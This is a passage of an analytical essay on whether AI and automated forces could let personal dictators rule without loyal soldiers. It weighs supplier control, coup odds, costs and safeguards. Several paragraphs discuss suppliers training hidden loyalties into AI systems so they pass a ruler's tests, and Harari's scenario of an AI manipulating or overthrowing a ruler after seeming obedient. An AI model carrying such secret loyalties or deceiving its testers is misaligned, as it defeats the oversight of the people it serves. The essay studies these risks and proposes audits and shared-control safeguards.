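Davidson and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the head of an AI company could replace its engineers with AI systems that obey him and do the maintenance themselves. This might free someone who controls the most advanced AI from depending on engineers. It would help a ruler who buys his systems from abroad much less, because he would still depend on the seller.

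Davidson himself doubts that a supplier could easily gain control of a whole army. He told AXRP that an automated force would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, and that making them all secretly obey one party might be very difficult. But that variety may also make it hard for the ruler to check that the systems obey him. He could try the old method of counterbalancing by buying from two rival suppliers, perhaps one American and one Chinese, but he would then have to worry about two foreign companies and possibly two foreign governments.

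A ruler is also unlikely to replace human soldiers with machines in one step. An unsigned comment under Roff's article on Duck of Minerva describes a force in which people still supervise riot-control robots remotely. The force would need fewer people, and these operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. Computer records would show what each operator did. This would help the ruler well before full automation, but it would also make each operator more important.

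Suppose 150 operators could do the work of Somoza's 7,500 guardsmen. Plotters need to win over a tenth of the force, and each person they approach has a 1 per cent chance of informing the ruler, independently of the others. In the old Guard they would have to approach at least 750 people, and the chance that nobody informed would be about 1 in 1,900. With 150 operators they would need only 15, and the chance would be 86 per cent. If closer supervision raised each operator's chance of informing to 10 per cent, the chance that all 15 kept quiet would fall to about 21 per cent. The ruler could also use the old payroll to pay each operator fifty times as much. But he would still depend heavily on 150 people, and a foreign government could afford to make them rival offers.

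### Machines that fear and rewards cannot reach

Sultanistic rulers control people through fear and rewards, and neither works on a machine in the usual way. Veitch argues that AI will therefore make authoritarian states less secure. The police cannot imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing, and it will not make sacrifices for the nation or the party. He concludes that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in any human sense.

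Veitch's objection matters less if the machines reliably do what the ruler tells them. Trujillo used threats and money because he wanted his officers to obey. The objection is much stronger if the machines sometimes disobey. A ruler who suspects a general can bribe him, move him or threaten his family. If he suspects an AI system, he can retrain it or switch it off, but he needs people or other AI systems to check whether that has worked.

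A ruler can test an AI system in a way he could never test his generals, because his staff can run copies of it through thousands of imaginary crises. Testing is less useful if the supplier has deliberately trained the system to pass. The dictator's dilemma would therefore continue as a technical problem. François Duvalier's talent for suspecting people, for example, would not have helped him find a hidden loyalty in a computer model.

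The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the ruler might lose control to the AI. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution toppled any. A dictator who relied on advanced AI would have a subordinate more capable than any general. Harari adds in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI system seeking control of a democracy might have to get past legislators, courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid person.

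Rulers have fallen under the influence of the few people they see. Habib Bourguiba's niece controlled his visitors in the 1980s, and an AI assistant that summarised every report and message could have at least as much influence. Harari's full scenario also requires the system to pursue aims of its own, and whether AI will do so is disputed. A simpler danger is that whoever configures the assistant could use it to influence the ruler.

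Harari's warning may not protect anyone from such a ruler. Davidson and his interviewer on AXRP discussed a president who wrongly believes his military AI is loyal to him. He would rely on it, though a president who knew it was unreliable would be foolish to do so. The AI might obey him for years before turning against him, and his opponents would suffer in the meantime.

### How far machines had come by late 2026

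In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. Severini describes how machine-gun vehicles and armed drones captured the ground, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. The attack shows that machines can replace some soldiers at the front, but soldiers elsewhere still had to control them.

Some weapons need less human direction. Severini reports that both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones, and that these have killed soldiers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an earlier report to the UN Security Council of autonomous drones attacking retreating forces in Libya, though that report left it unclear whether the drones were choosing their own targets at the time. Radio jamming encourages the use of autonomous drones, because a drone that can find its own target can keep working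 after it loses contact with its operator. Both armies also guide drones through long fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range.

AI agents have also become much better at office work. By late 2026, they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could work together in large teams.

Drones can kill soldiers in trenches, but they are still far from able to replace the National Guard. The Guard searched houses, ran prisons, collected taxes and stood at street corners for weeks. It also had to tell rebels from frightened shopkeepers, though it often failed or did not try. To replace it, machines would have to do most of this work, repair one another, and keep working when someone cut the power. No country has machines that can do this. Davidson and colleagues say that all the dangers they describe depend on AI well beyond what existed when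 they wrote in 2025.

Cost is also an obstacle for a small country. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If 7,500 guardsmen each worked fifty hours a week, replacing them would take 19.5 million hours of robot work a year. At $18 an hour, that would cost $351 million, or about a third of Nicaragua's 1974 tax revenue, adjusted for inflation. At $1 an hour, it would cost under 2 per cent of that revenue. These prices are for general-purpose robots, none of which can yet do a guardsman's job.

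Severini expects countries with plenty of available soldiers and little access to advanced electronics to automate more slowly. Most countries that have had sultanistic rulers fit that description. François Duvalier paid most of his Macoutes nothing, so replacing them with machines would have meant spending more money to get obedience. A ruler with Niyazov's gas income could afford the machines much sooner, though he would still need foreign chips and parts.

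Roff expected weaker states to buy autonomous weapons openly or on the black market. In 2016 she complained that most of the debate about these weapons was about war and neglected how rulers might use them at home. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding. Rules written for war may also do little to protect protesters from their own government.

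### Safeguards, and where they would work

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards mainly for democracies. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, and to refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI system. This would preserve something like a soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order, and could do so in every copy of the system. But the law would not always be clear, and people may hesitate to let an armed machine decide that its commander is wrong.

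The protection that law-abiding AI offers also depends on what the law says. François Duvalier changed Haiti's constitution so that his teenage son could succeed him, and Niyazov ruled by decree. An AI that followed their laws would have carried out much of what they wanted. Law-abiding AI could do more good earlier, while courts and legislatures can still refuse a would-be ruler's demands.

Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining the inside of a model, its training data and the code that produced it, as well as its answers. The 2026 result on secret loyalties supports this advice. Independent auditors would need access that companies may not want to give, and a personal ruler could appoint his own auditors.

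Several people would share control of military AI, so that no single person could direct enough of it to take over the country. Important orders would need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps judges could block them. Governments would also buy from several independent suppliers, so that one company could not build a hidden loyalty into the AI used by all their forces. Shared control works only if the people who share it can refuse one another, and in Somoza's Nicaragua the senior officials would have been his half-brother and his son.

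Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove some of these protections. They think the protections would still help, because many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Some protections would also be outside one leader's control, such as the terms on which a company sells its systems to a government.

In countries that already have a personal ruler, the only safeguard left may be the terms on which AI companies sell their systems. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that the companies could refuse to sell to the countries where a coup seemed most worrying. Davidson replied that they might also sell systems with guardrails against helping a leader concentrate power. He worries that refusing to sell would only delay the problem, because he expects China to develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies.
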